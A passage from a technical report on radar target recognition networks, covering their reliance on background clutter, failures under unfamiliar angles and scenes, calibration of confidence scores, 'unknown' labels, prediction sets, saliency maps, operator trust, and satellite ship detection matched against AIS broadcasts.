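The 98.5% is a reason to interpret the 73.3% cautiously. The vehicle and the ground each carry enough information for a high score, so these figures don't show which one a network uses when it has both. Belloni's team came closer to answering that question by training a network on whole images and blacking out parts only in the test. According to Shaya's summary, accuracy fell from 98% to 33% without the clutter and to 27% without the vehicle. But the training images had no blacked-out areas, so part of both drops may have come from the unfamiliar input.

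Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided the credit with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the target T, its shadow S and the clutter C. Let v be the network's score for the correct class when only the listed regions are visible and faint noise fills the rest. The credit due to clutter is the average difference it makes over every order in which the regions could appear:

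φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Across eight networks, clutter received between 27% and 50% of the credit. Choosing the network with the best test score, 98.2%, would have meant choosing the one that depended most on clutter and least on the vehicle, which received only 27% of the credit.

The shares are approximate because they depend on what fills the hidden regions. The finding that clutter matters is more secure, because several groups reached it using different methods. Heiligers and Huizing (2018), whom Shaya also reviews, mapped the pixels that most influenced a network that was 97.6% accurate and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten classes.

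Contrast is part of the explanation. Li and colleagues measured how much brighter each vehicle was than the grass around it and found that this ratio varied by class in much the same way in training and test images. When they gave every image a random ratio within a narrow range, the share of the classification attributed to clutter fell. The larger networks still used the texture of the grass, which this treatment doesn't change. Vegetation can differ in height, density and water content even on a flat field, but nobody outside the programme can fully trace the cause, because the relevant details of the collection aren't public.

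### Forty vehicles in five places

By 2025, researchers proposing new methods wanted a harder test. *SAR-GTR* (2025), which describes one such method, calls MSTAR insufficient because it is small and its conditions are idealized. Liu's team at China's National University of Defense Technology had spent nearly two years on a replacement. A drone carrying radars in two wavelength bands imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle, from mini cars to trucks, in a city, a factory, a wood, a sandy area and a patch of bare soil. The data set, ATRNet-STAR, has images with a resolution of 12 to 15 cm and includes official tests that change one condition between training and testing.

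The table gives the percentage of targets named correctly in those tests. ConvNeXt is a recent network first trained on photographs, and SARATR-X is one first trained on radar images. Guessing would score 2.5%.

| Test images compared with training images | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | Best of ten methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 96.0 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| Different wavelength band | 88.4 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
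| Different polarization | 83.1 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Trained at 15° depression, tested at 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1 | 39.9 | 43.1 |
| Trained on 60° of the circle, tested on the rest | 21.1 | 26.4 | 29.0 |
| Trained on sand and soil, tested in city, factory and wood | 16.5 | 19.5 | 33.6 |

Scores fell modestly when the radar signal changed and drastically when the viewpoint or place did. The smaller training sets in the changed conditions explain little of this. The matched test had 68,091 training images and the new-scene test had 19,584, but Liu's team also ran a matched test with only 18,071 images and 50 target types, including MSTAR's ten, and SARATR-X still scored 85.2%.

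The matched score is probably too high. The radar recorded each view in four polarizations, and Liu and colleagues divided the images at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing. If they treated the four versions as separate images, about 97% of test images (1 − 0.3³) would have at least one of their other three versions in the training set, showing the same vehicle in the same spot on the same pass.

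Such overlap would also help a network that could see only the background. Shaya repeated his experiment on ATRNet-STAR with an 80-pixel square, using fewer training images than Liu's team:

| | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched conditions | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% |
| New scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% |

A network can thus identify the vehicle from its surroundings almost two times in three, as long as the surroundings are familiar. The vehicle's shadow probably explains little of that 63.3%, although the square doesn't cover all of it. At a depression angle of 15°, a truck 3 m high casts a shadow about 11 m long, and the square reaches only some 5 or 6 m from the vehicle's middle, so the network could be getting some information about the vehicle's shape. But vehicles cast shadows in new scenes too, and there the background-only network scored just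 6.9%.

Accuracy on whole images fell from 96.8% on held-out images of the training scenes to 22.8% in new scenes, a loss of 74 points. The background contributed to this loss, since accuracy in new scenes was 8 points higher without it. But a network that saw only the vehicle still lost 64 points, so much of the loss must come from changes to the vehicle's own signature, such as radar shadow from buildings and layover from nearby trees.

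### The cost of an unfamiliar angle

Depression angle is easier to study than scenery because it is a single number. Shaya trained networks on every combination of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°, always with 230 images per type, and tested them at the angles he had left out. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. In MSTAR's standard test, the training and test angles differ by only 2°.

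Adding training angles did not help unless one was closer to the test angle. Tested at 45°, a network trained only at 30° scored 71.0%, while one trained at both 15° and 30° scored 63.9% because half of its images came from 15°, the less useful angle.

More images from the wrong angle may not help much either. Liu's team trained ConvNeXt on 24,361 images at 15°, about three times as many as Shaya used, and it scored 21.3% at 60°, compared with 22.4% for Shaya's version. The two teams trained and tested somewhat differently, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that more images make up for an angle that nobody has collected.

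Real collections of reference images have gaps for some vehicles but not others, and networks recognize the affected vehicles less often than if every vehicle had the same gap. In another of Shaya's experiments, 30 types had training images at both 15° and 60°, while the remaining ten had them only at 15°. He rotated the groups so that every type was among the ten in turn. At 60°, the network correctly named the types without 60° training images 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at that angle.

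The network labeled 89.5% of the images of missing vehicles as one of the 30 well-covered types, probably because it had learned another shortcut. Only those 30 types appeared at 60° in training, so the network came to treat the look of a steep image as evidence for one of them. It was right 68.6% of the time on the well-covered types, and a user who checked it only on those would have had no warning that it mislabeled the others.

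Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications, but his results include only the labels and not the scores behind them, so they do not show how confident the network was. The network also could not answer "unknown", so an analyst who received only the label would have seen a familiar name for a vehicle the software could not recognise.

### Networks that learn from radar images first

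There are many radar images, but few are labelled. SARATR-X, a network built by a group that overlaps with Liu's team, was trained on about 180,000 radar images to fill in parts that had been hidden. Its developers expected this to teach it general features of radar images, so that it would need fewer labelled examples later. Models trained on a large general collection before a specific task are called foundation models.

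Under matched conditions, SARATR-X scored about 10 points higher than a network of the same basic design that had not learned from radar images. SARATR-X also had the best scores of all ten methods when the wavelength band or polarization changed.

Training SARATR-X to fill in hidden patches of radar images did not stop it from relying on the background. On MSTAR, Shaya found that SARATR-X and ConvNeXt both scored 99.1% with whole images, and that with the vehicle hidden SARATR-X still scored 79.2% and ConvNeXt 73.3%. The pattern on ATRNet-STAR was similar. This kind of training may mostly teach a network to model ground texture, since ground makes up so much of the image, but Shaya did not test this explanation.

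In Shaya's tests on new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% and ConvNeXt 22.8%, whereas Liu's team had found SARATR-X slightly ahead. Which model does better in unfamiliar scenes seems to depend on training, and both do poorly there. Shaya tested only one foundation model with one training recipe, so his result is a reason for caution about SARATR-X but doesn't establish how foundation models perform in general.

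### Decoys, concealment and altered images

The changes described so far, in geography and geometry, are accidental, but an opponent can also cause errors on purpose. A decoy returns echoes like those of a real target, so a classifier that compares echoes can work as designed and still produce a false alarm. Concealment weakens or breaks up a vehicle's echoes, or puts the vehicle next to other strong reflectors, so that the detector misses it.

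Adversarial changes exploit the boundaries that a network in effect draws between classes. Some images lie so close to a boundary that a small alteration in a particular direction can change the label while the image looks the same to an analyst. Zhou and colleagues list such changes, along with electronic jamming, among the conditions a recognition system should withstand.

The evidence for these effects differs greatly in how close it comes to a real radar looking at a real object:

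| Change | Physical or digital | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radar camouflage | Physical, 1993 Lincoln Laboratory trial | System kept 70% of covered vehicles and 100% of uncovered ones |
| Decoy launchers | Physical, 1991 Gulf War | Crews attacked some, but nobody measured the effect on recognition software |
| Nearby trees and buildings | Physical, ATRNet-STAR | Contributed to the low scores in new scenes |
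| Hidden vehicle or clutter | Digital, MSTAR | Accuracy fell from 98% to about 30% |
| Different clutter pasted around the vehicle | Digital, MSTAR | Accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%, according to work Shaya reviews |
| Adversarial changes | Digital, in the attack studies that Li and colleagues cite | Small shifts in the signature misled networks |

Someone editing a radar image can change any pixel independently, but a real reflector affects several pixels at once, and its echo changes as the radar moves. So an alteration that works in an image file may have no physical counterpart, or may work from only one direction. The attacker may also need to know a lot about the network.

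Digital tests can also make a problem look simpler than it is. Researchers usually simulate an obstructed vehicle by setting part of the image to zero. Liu and colleagues compared this with real obstructions in their own images and found that the two looked different. A network that recognizes vehicles in the simulated images may therefore still fail when a tree blocks part of a real one.

The physical evidence is therefore strongest for camouflage and decoys, the oldest methods. Decoys may also be harder for an operator to catch than adversarial changes, because a good decoy can fool the person as well as the software.

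### How far better data closes the gap

Developers can reasonably answer that these failures come from the networks' training, which can be changed. Shaya's own results are some of the best evidence for this. When the networks had training images only at 15°, they scored 41.0% at 45°, and adding more such images had not made a large difference. When half of a type's images came from 45° instead, accuracy on that type rose to 81.1%, with the same total number of images per type.

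Altered copies of training images can substitute for some new data. Belloni's team worked with scale models of three armoured vehicles in a laboratory, and changed the turret positions, background and viewing angle between training and test. Their network scored 78.5% when trained on the original images alone, and 92.5% when the team added copies that were shifted and overlaid with artificial noise. Identifying three types of vehicle in a laboratory, though, is much easier than searching open country.

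Simulation may help with vehicles that are unavailable for radar imaging. *SAMPLE*, a data set of ten military vehicles, pairs each real image with a synthetic one computed from a three-dimensional model. In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues reported that six networks trained only on the synthetic images correctly identified between 87% and 94% of the vehicles in the real ones. This is encouraging because the networks could not have memorised the grass in the real images.

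How people prepare the images also matters. Kreucher, in *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, trained more than thirty network designs on the synthetic images, running each 100 times with each of six kinds of preprocessing. Methods that limited the influence of a few extremely bright pixels generally did better than those borrowed from photography. But the synthetic images had been matched to the real ones in viewing angle and vehicle configuration, so neither result shows how the networks would perform with a vehicle in an unexpected state.

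Training methods that target the background have had partial success. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) proposed a training penalty to stop background features from influencing the label. On ATRNet-STAR, the best method in new scenes was one that also learned to outline the vehicle. It scored 33.6%, twice ConvNeXt's score, and 27.6% in the wood, compared with ConvNeXt's 4.2%. It still misidentified about two thirds of the vehicles in new scenes.

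The evidence supports retraining when developers know what will change and can obtain images of it. An army or navy can image its own vehicles by radar from every angle. It has far less access to an opponent's newest launcher, which the opponent can alter once the retrained network is in service. In the angle experiment, filling the gaps for 30 types made the network worse on the ten that still had gaps, so a more complete image library could increase errors on the vehicles that are hardest to image.

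An easier precaution is to check whether the software has suitable reference images before trusting its answer. The system always has the depression angle of a new image and can compare it with the angles on file for each type. Shaya proposes that it pass the image to an analyst when the difference is large. This doesn't require a better network, but it would not catch an unfamiliar scene, a decoy or a vehicle type that is not in the library.

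## Showing operators confidence, doubt and reasons

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test in which experimental target recognition software was right "maybe about 25 percent" of the time while its stated confidence was about 90%. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports his account. The software had worked well in ideal conditions, when one sensor viewed a lone surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Its accuracy fell when it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead.

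The story is based on Simpson's spoken remarks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ukraine defense* (2021), a news digest of 13 December, credits Defense One, so it confirms the date but not the result. Defense One doesn't give the number of images or the type of sensor, which may not have been radar. Simpson's phrase "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time" could mean either an average confidence score of 90% or a high score on nine labels in ten.

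The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so this account doesn't show which change caused the fall. A fall of this size would not be surprising for radar, though. Shaya trained networks at a depression angle of 15° and tested them at 60°, where they classified only 22% of vehicles correctly.

Simpson said the high confidence worried him more than the low accuracy. Operators who know that labels are usually wrong can check each one or ignore them all, but a displayed confidence of 90% gives them a reason to skip the check.

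### When 95% means 70%

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of labels that prove right. To test this, engineers sort labels into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − s_b|

Here n_b is the number of labels in group b, N is the total number of labels, a_b is the share of labels in the group that are right, and s_b is the group's average score. If every label in the Air Force test had a score of 90% and a quarter were right, the error would be 0.65.

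Suppose an operator sees 100 labels, each shown with 95% confidence, and 70 are correct. The stated confidence is 25 percentage points too high. Whether this leads to bad decisions depends on the action, because the threshold rule from the Scud hunt sets a minimum probability that the target is real for each action. The losses in this table are invented.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm, relative to a miss | Chance required | Justified at 95%? | Justified at 70%? |
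|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take another radar image | 0.02 | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Send an aircraft to look | 1 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Strike, lower cost | 4 | 80% | Yes | No |
| Strike, middle cost | 10 | 91% | Yes | No |
| Strike, higher cost | 20 | 95.2% | No | No |

The inflated score doesn't change the decision for actions where a false alarm does little harm, or under the most cautious strike policy. It does change the decision when a false alarm is between about 2.3 and 19 times as bad as a miss. At a ratio of 10, the operator would expect striking all 100 objects to do 50 units of harm and leaving them alone to do 95. The actual figures would be 300 for striking and 70 for leaving them alone.

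A low average error can hide this problem. If the software also produced 900 labels with accurate scores, the overall ECE would be only 0.025, but the scores on the 100 labels an operator was most likely to act on would still be 25 points too high. Good calibration alone also does not make a system useful. In an area where seven objects in ten are launchers, software that labels everything "launcher, 70%" has an ECE of zero but does not distinguish launchers from trucks.

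### Correcting the scores

The simplest common repair is temperature scaling. A neural network produces a raw number z for each class, and a standard formula turns these numbers into percentages. Temperature scaling divides them all by a constant T first:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Dividing the network's raw scores by a T above 1 before converting them to percentages pulls the percentages closer together but never changes the label. Engineers choose T using labelled images that the network did not train on, so that the percentages match its accuracy on those images. If the network can answer only "launcher" or "truck", and its raw score for "launcher" is higher by 2.94, the result is "launcher, 95%" with T at 1 and "launcher, 70%" with T at 3.5.

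The repair works as long as new images resemble those engineers used to choose T. In a place where only 25% of labels are right, a T of 3.5 would still lower a 95% score to 70%. No value of T could lower it to 25%, because the higher of two class scores is always at least 50%. If engineers had chosen T for the Air Force program using images from its first sensor, where it performed well, they would have had little reason to lower its scores.

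The correct percentage also depends on how many lookalikes there are. Bray and Erteza (2021), in *Next-Gen SAR ATR*, concede that the older recognition system at Sandia National Laboratories could not calculate confidence correctly without knowing the ratio of targets to confusers, which are objects that resemble targets. The reason is Bayes' rule. If L is how many times more often a given score occurs with a target than with a confuser, then

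odds that the label is right = L × (number of targets / number of confusers)

If a score has a likelihood ratio L of 19, the label has a 95% chance of being right where targets and confusers are equally common. With ten confusers for each target the chance falls to 66%, and with a hundred it falls to 16%, even though the image is the same. In an unfamiliar area, nobody knows the ratio of confusers to targets.

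*An informative confidence metric for ATR* (Richards, Bow and Bray, 2003), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, showed that recognisers that seem similar can differ fundamentally in whether they can identify targets with high confidence. The formula suggests one way this can happen. If a recogniser's best possible match has an L of 19, no image can justify more than 16% confidence where confusers outnumber targets by a hundred to one.

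### A less specific label

Software that cannot tell two types of personnel carrier apart can report "personnel carrier" instead. It adds up the probabilities of all the types in each broader category and reports the most specific label whose total passes a threshold. The training images need labels at several levels. Liu and colleagues labelled the images in the ATRNet-STAR dataset by class, subclass and type.

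Some published probabilities for MSTAR vehicles show how the method could work. They come from *PAHD* (Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a network that shows the decision-maker its most likely labels and the pixels that influenced them. The last column applies an 80% threshold to these probabilities, with "personnel carrier" and "armoured vehicle" as the broader categories.

| Vehicle in the image | Most likely type | Broader label |
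|---|---|---|
| 2S1 howitzer | 2S1, 53% | Armoured vehicle, 97% |
| BTR-70 personnel carrier | BMP-2, 46% | Personnel carrier, 92% |
| T-72 tank | BRDM-2, 27% | Armoured vehicle, 84% |

All three broader labels are right, but two of the three specific ones are wrong. These are only three hand-picked images, and "armoured vehicle" covers eight of MSTAR's ten types. A label that broad doesn't tell an operator whose vehicle it is. In the 1991 Scud hunt, "large wheeled vehicle" would have been correct for both a launcher and a fuel truck.

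A broader label can still be the best answer for a type of object missing from the software's training data, such as "truck" for a new model of truck. *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* (2022) argues that rejecting an unfamiliar object is often a mistake when it belongs to a known category.

### "Vehicle-like" objects at Sandia

Sandia built a system that usually starts with a broad label and adds a specific one only if the evidence is good enough. Erteza (2021), in *SIS-AOP*, describes how it works in six steps:

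1. The software reads a radar image in a standard format, which lets it use images from different satellites and aircraft.
2. It prepares the image for processing.
3. A fast detector marks "vehicle-like" objects.
4. A network discards marks that look like clutter.
5. The software names the type of vehicle if the match is good enough.
6. It writes the labels and positions to a file for people or other programs to use.

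Bray and Erteza define "vehicle-like" as more like a vehicle than like a building or natural clutter, so a vehicle-like object may not be a vehicle. Erteza starts with this category because nobody can collect enough labelled images of every vehicle, at every angle and on every kind of ground. Searching for one type of vehicle at a few known sites is easier because developers can gather examples of exactly what they need.

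The software identifies an object's type by comparing the object with models that Sandia computes from three-dimensional designs. It compares which pixels are relatively bright or dark and ignores their absolute brightness. Each type has its own model, so the software can leave an object unidentified if it matches all of them poorly. An ordinary neural network, by contrast, gives percentages that add up to 100 even when the object is none of the possible types.

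Erteza reports that the clutter filter cut false alarms tenfold in very easy terrain and a hundredfold in the worst example. These ratios are the developer's own figures. The Lincoln Laboratory detector of 1998 produced 170 false alarms per square kilometre. Even a hundredfold cut would leave 1.7, which is still far too many for a wide search.

A preliminary filter from another Sandia project, which SIS-AOP does not use, gives some idea of how well a broad category works for a new vehicle. Its developers trained it on nine MSTAR vehicles and on natural clutter. In the test it kept all 274 images of a tenth vehicle, a bulldozer, and let through only 5 of 20,325 clutter images. However, the clutter included no buildings, and the filter may have recognised the ground around the bulldozer, since the backgrounds in MSTAR images are a strong clue to what the images show. The filter also labelled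 the bulldozer a "target", and someone would still have to find out whether it was military or civilian.

### "Unknown"

Standard training assumes that every object belongs to a known class, as Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*. It doesn't train the network to label objects "unknown", so a high score means only that one known class fits better than the others.

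Unfamiliar objects can score high, so rejecting objects with low scores will not catch them all. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) measured this on photographs of birds. The classifier wrongly accepted 16% of birds from unknown species as known. Among the unknown birds to which it assigned at least 90% confidence, it accepted 44%. An office that sends only low-confidence cases to an analyst would miss these high-confidence errors.

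In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) tested a different signal on radar images of military vehicles. They trained networks to name ten types and reject three others, then added types the networks had never seen. Just before naming a vehicle, each network reduces the image to 128 numbers. Training pushes these numbers up for the ten types and towards zero for vehicles it should reject. The software takes the square root of the sum of their squares and answers "unknown" if the result is below a threshold.

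The table shows how the results changed with real training images and with more networks. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen known vehicle gets a higher value than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training images | Networks | Separation | Known vehicles named correctly | Correct answers, counting "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 1 | 0.82 | 43% | 41% |
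| Simulated only | 25, averaged | 0.80 | 35% | 32% |
| Simulated and 250 real | 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 71% |
| Simulated and 250 real | 25, averaged | 0.95 | 92% | 74% |

The accuracy of the best set of averaged networks fell from 92% to 74% when it also had to decide which vehicles were unfamiliar. A more complex way of combining the networks reached 76%. Many of the errors were unfamiliar vehicles mistaken for one of the same two known types. Operators could use this pattern to decide which names to doubt most.

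In the second row, averaging 25 networks made results worse when all of them had trained only on simulated images. Networks with the same gaps in their training can all give the same wrong answer, so an operator shouldn't treat their agreement as 25 independent confirmations.

In a wide search, an "unknown" label would reduce the operator's load but not solve the problem of rare targets. In the earlier example of 90 true marks and 14,000 false ones, suppose the software labeled 90% of the false marks and 10% of the launchers "unknown". It would still identify 1,400 false marks and 81 launchers as targets. The "unknown" marks would also include any launcher of a new design, so an operator who never checks them will miss vehicles that are not in the library.

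### A set of possible labels

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set, such as "BMP-2 or BTR-70". The user chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, and a second group of labelled images determines how large the sets must be. A simplified version of the method in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) works as follows for a target of 90%:

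1. Take 99 labelled images that the network did not train on.
2. For each image, rank the labels by probability and add up the probabilities of those ranked above the true one. If the true label comes first, the total is zero.
3. Sort the 99 totals from lowest to highest and call the 90th τ.
4. For a new image, include every label for which the labels ranked above it add up to no more than τ.

If the new image comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its own total is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than τ, in which case the set contains the true label:

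P(true label is in the set) ≥ 90%

Suppose τ is 0.70. For the 2S1 howitzer in the earlier table, Wijeratne's probabilities give a set of two, the 2S1 and an air-defence gun. The BTR-70 also gets a set of two, the BTR-70 and the BMP-2. The T-72 gets a set of four because the network spread its probability over several vehicles. Each set contains the right answer, and the operator can tell from the longer set that the T-72 image is harder to classify.

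In *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024) calibrated the networks' scores and then built prediction sets for radar images. They used only a small amount of real radar data for training and calibration, a realistic limit when the targets are an opponent's vehicles.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all target types. With ten equally common types, the sets could include the true label 95% of the time for nine of them and 45% of the time for the launcher, and still average 90%. An operator who cares only about launchers would need a separate guarantee for launchers, and enough launcher images to calculate it.

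The guarantee also applies only under conditions like those used for calibration, so it does not extend to a city if engineers calibrated the sets on grassland. If the vehicle is missing from the library, no set can contain the right answer unless the developers add "unknown" as an option.

### Doubt from repeated answers

A Bayesian neural network has a range of plausible values for each of its internal numbers, instead of one fixed value as in an ordinary network. The software classifies the image T times, drawing a new set of values each time. It averages the answers to get the label and its probabilities. The variation among the answers measures what the network has not learned.

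Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, use this measure of disagreement:

I = H(average of the answers) − average of H(each answer)

H is entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose two runs both give "50% tank, 50% truck". The average and each answer have an entropy of 1 bit, so the difference, I, is 0. The runs agree that the image is ambiguous. Now suppose one run gives "100% tank" and the other "100% truck". The average is still 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each answer has an entropy of zero, so I is 1 bit. An operator who saw only the average could not tell these cases apart, though more training data might resolve the second and probably would not resolve the first.

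Ye and colleagues used the measure to detect tampering. An attacker could change a vehicle's radar signature by attaching a few small reflectors to it. On MSTAR, one simulated reflector cut the accuracy of three ordinary networks from 97–98% to 38–48%, and three reflectors cut it to 8–17%.

The user chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, and the software sets the threshold for I accordingly. With a false-alarm rate of 10% on untouched images, the Bayesian networks detected 66% to 86% of the altered ones. At 20%, they detected 81% to 92%.

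Most warnings could still be false in service. If one image in a hundred contains an altered vehicle, 1,000 images include 10 altered and 990 normal ones. A network that catches 90% of the altered images and flags 20% of the normal ones would give 9 true warnings and 198 false ones. The reflectors in the test also existed only in the edited images, since the MSTAR flights took place in the 1990s. Tampering also differs from an unfamiliar scene, so these results don't show that I would have risen in a case like the Air Force test.

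### Maps of what influenced a label

A saliency map highlights the pixels that most influenced a label. One way to make it is to cover small patches of the image in turn and record how far the score for the chosen class drops. Another is to calculate how much the score f would change if a pixel's brightness x_i changed slightly:

saliency of pixel i = |∂f / ∂x_i|

Bauer and colleagues applied nine methods to six networks, so one radar image could yield 54 maps. Covering small patches gave clean maps centred on the vehicle, while two other methods gave noisy ones. The researchers also checked whether hiding the highlighted pixels changed the score as much as the map implied. One method passed this check on all six networks and another on only two. They cite work by Adebayo and others in which some widely used maps did not depend on what the network had learned.

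Many methods for mapping which parts of an image a network relies on use a black image to represent missing information, but a radar shadow is already nearly black. Covering it with black changes little, so the map can understate how much the network relies on the shadow.

Wijeratne's PAHD network derives its maps from its own layers. It treats each pixel as a point linked to its eight neighbours, finds the points that contributed most to its classification, and traces them back to the image. It correctly classified 99.20% of MSTAR vehicles. The paper calls this the highest accuracy of the methods it compares, though one of its tables lists another method at 99.30%.

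Wijeratne and colleagues found that the network relied mainly on the vehicle and its shadow when it labeled an image correctly, but often on the background when it made an error. When it mistook the BTR-70 for a BMP-2, the highlighted pixels were scattered over the ground, and when it mistook the T-72 for a BRDM-2, hardly any were on the tank. These are examples, and the paper gives no count of how often the pattern held. The network can't have made many errors, since an accuracy of 99.2% on the usual MSTAR test sets of 2,425 or 3,203 images leaves roughly 19 to 26.

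Other networks don't clearly follow the pattern. The accurate network that Heiligers and Huizing mapped relied on clutter for most of its classes, so many of its correct labels must have depended on the background too.

### Using a map before knowing the answer

Wijeratne and colleagues advise decision-makers not to depend solely on the software when it has misclassified a vehicle. An officer cannot follow this advice as written, because nobody knows whether a label is wrong when it appears on the screen. The officer can instead distrust any label whose map highlights the background. How much to distrust it depends on how often wrong labels have such maps and how often correct ones do, but the paper gives neither rate.

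Suppose the rates are 80% for wrong labels and 10% for correct ones. This table applies them to 1,000 labels.

| Accuracy of the software | Correct labels with a background map | Wrong labels with a background map | Chance that such a label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.2%, as on MSTAR | 99 | 6 | 6% |
| 25%, as in the Air Force test | 25 | 600 | 96% |

On MSTAR, an officer who rejected every label with a background map would discard about 16 correct labels for each wrong one. In conditions like the Air Force test's, the same policy would work very well. But an officer who knew which conditions applied would already know most of what they could learn from the map.

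A reassuring map is also weak evidence that a label is right. Bauer and colleagues cite a warning from Rudin, a critic of such methods, that maps for wrong labels can look much like maps for correct ones. With a good decoy of a launcher, for example, the network would probably respond to the decoy's echoes and shadow, and the map would highlight them as it would for a real launcher.

Maps seem more useful to developers, who know the correct labels and can look at thousands of images. If the maps often highlight the grass, developers can retrain the network before anyone relies on it. Ye and colleagues propose a narrower use for operators, a map that appears only after a warning and points to the likely reflectors. Their maps highlighted between 69% and 94% of those reflectors, but this doesn't show whether a person would have noticed the tampering.

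### What people do with the extra information

Flynn's and Wijeratne's teams tested software without operators, so their results can't show that anyone would decide better. Experiments with people give some indication, though some resemble a SAR analyst's work more closely than others.

The Israeli study of trained SAR analysts is the closest match for confidence values. The analysts adjusted their caution in the right direction, but they received only one figure for a whole block of images. Spain's participants received a value with each piece of advice on simulated SAR images, and trusted the advice too much when the value was low. Calibration alone might therefore not be enough, since even a well-calibrated "25%" could leave people too trusting. "Unknown" might be harder to misread, though that is a guess.

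The closest comparison for sets of labels is the ranked list that Entin and colleagues tested on artificial silhouettes, not radar images. The list's value depended on how many false alarms the software made. A conformal set differs somewhat because its length varies with the difficulty of the image and it contains the correct label at a known rate, at least in familiar conditions. These differences might help people notice when the software is having trouble classifying an image.

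A set of possible labels still leaves the final choice to a person, who may be no better at it than the software. The 1997 volunteers often confused the launcher with a similar truck among the pines, so "launcher or truck" would have been accurate but of little help to them. Such a set is most useful if it prompts the operator to request a sharper image or another sensor that can tell the two apart.

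A different risk is that explanations could make operators more confident but no more accurate. Bauer and colleagues suggest that explanations can increase confidence in using networks when the stakes are high, but in the 1997 experiment confidence rose without any gain in accuracy. A trial of saliency maps would therefore have to count correct and incorrect decisions.

The same analysts could read comparable images with a label alone, then with a score, a set or a map. Researchers would record hits, false alarms, time taken and how often the analysts asked for another image. Some of the images should come from unfamiliar places and include decoys, so that the software is sometimes wrong with a high score. The display helps analysts who catch those errors, but those who accept them faster would be better off without it.

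## Finding ships by radar satellite

Radar finds ships more easily than vehicles on land, because a steel hull reflects strongly and the sea around it is mostly dark in the image. Ship detections are also easier to check, because many ships broadcast their positions and a coastguard can send an aircraft or a boat to look at one that doesn't. In 2025 the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) delivered 16,710 satellite images, and 78 organisations used its surveillance service. Its published examples include a Spanish customs case against drug smugglers, a fisheries patrol and a sea rescue.

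### From a bright spot to a patrol boat

Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites provide free radar images with a resolution of about 20 m. A 30 m steel trawler fishing in a closed reserve with its transponder off would appear as a few bright pixels in an image about 29,000 pixels wide.

The first steps here follow *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024), which mapped ships and offshore structures worldwide for the non-profit Global Fishing Watch. Its detector works much like Lincoln Laboratory's, but the sea is so dark that its threshold could be 14 to 24 standard deviations. A neural network then rejects spots that aren't objects and estimates the length of the rest. The estimate is typically off by 22 m, so the trawler's estimated length could be that of a small boat or a 50 m ship.

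Next, the software compares the spot with broadcasts from the automatic identification system (AIS), the transponders that ships carry to avoid collisions. The broadcasts seldom coincide with the image. A ship that reported eight minutes earlier at 12 knots has moved 3 km since, and may have turned. Paolo's team used a year of AIS data to map where ships of each type and speed tend to be some minutes before and after a report. Each possible pairing of a broadcast with a spot gets a score:

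score = p × L_detect × L_match

p is the probability density for the broadcasting ship at that spot, L_detect is the chance that the radar would have detected the ship, and L_match measures how well the two lengths agree, so a 300 m tanker is unlikely to be paired with the trawler's spot. The software accepts the best pairing, removes that ship and spot, and repeats.

Setting the minimum score for a match too high makes broadcasting ships look silent, and setting it too low can give a silent ship a neighbour's identity. Paolo and colleagues estimated that the radar should have detected broadcasting ships 17 million times, and chose the minimum that gave 17 million matches. This makes the total about right but doesn't guarantee that any single match is correct.

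No broadcast matches the trawler, so the software flags it. An analyst might see the flag in Skylight, a free service from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle (Beukema, Bastani and colleagues, 2023, *Satellite Imagery and AI*). Skylight maps matched ships in black and unmatched ones in red, with a small cut-out of the image for each. The cut-out helps the analyst reject a rock or a wind turbine, but with 10 m pixels it seldom shows what kind of ship the spot is.

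The mark is also about five hours old, mostly because of the wait for the satellite's data. At 10 knots the trawler could now be up to 93 km away, anywhere in a circle of 27,000 km². If it is still trawling at 4 knots, the circle is about 4,300 km². In April 2025 Sentinel-1 returned to the same waters only about every two weeks, so the analyst would need another sensor for a second look.

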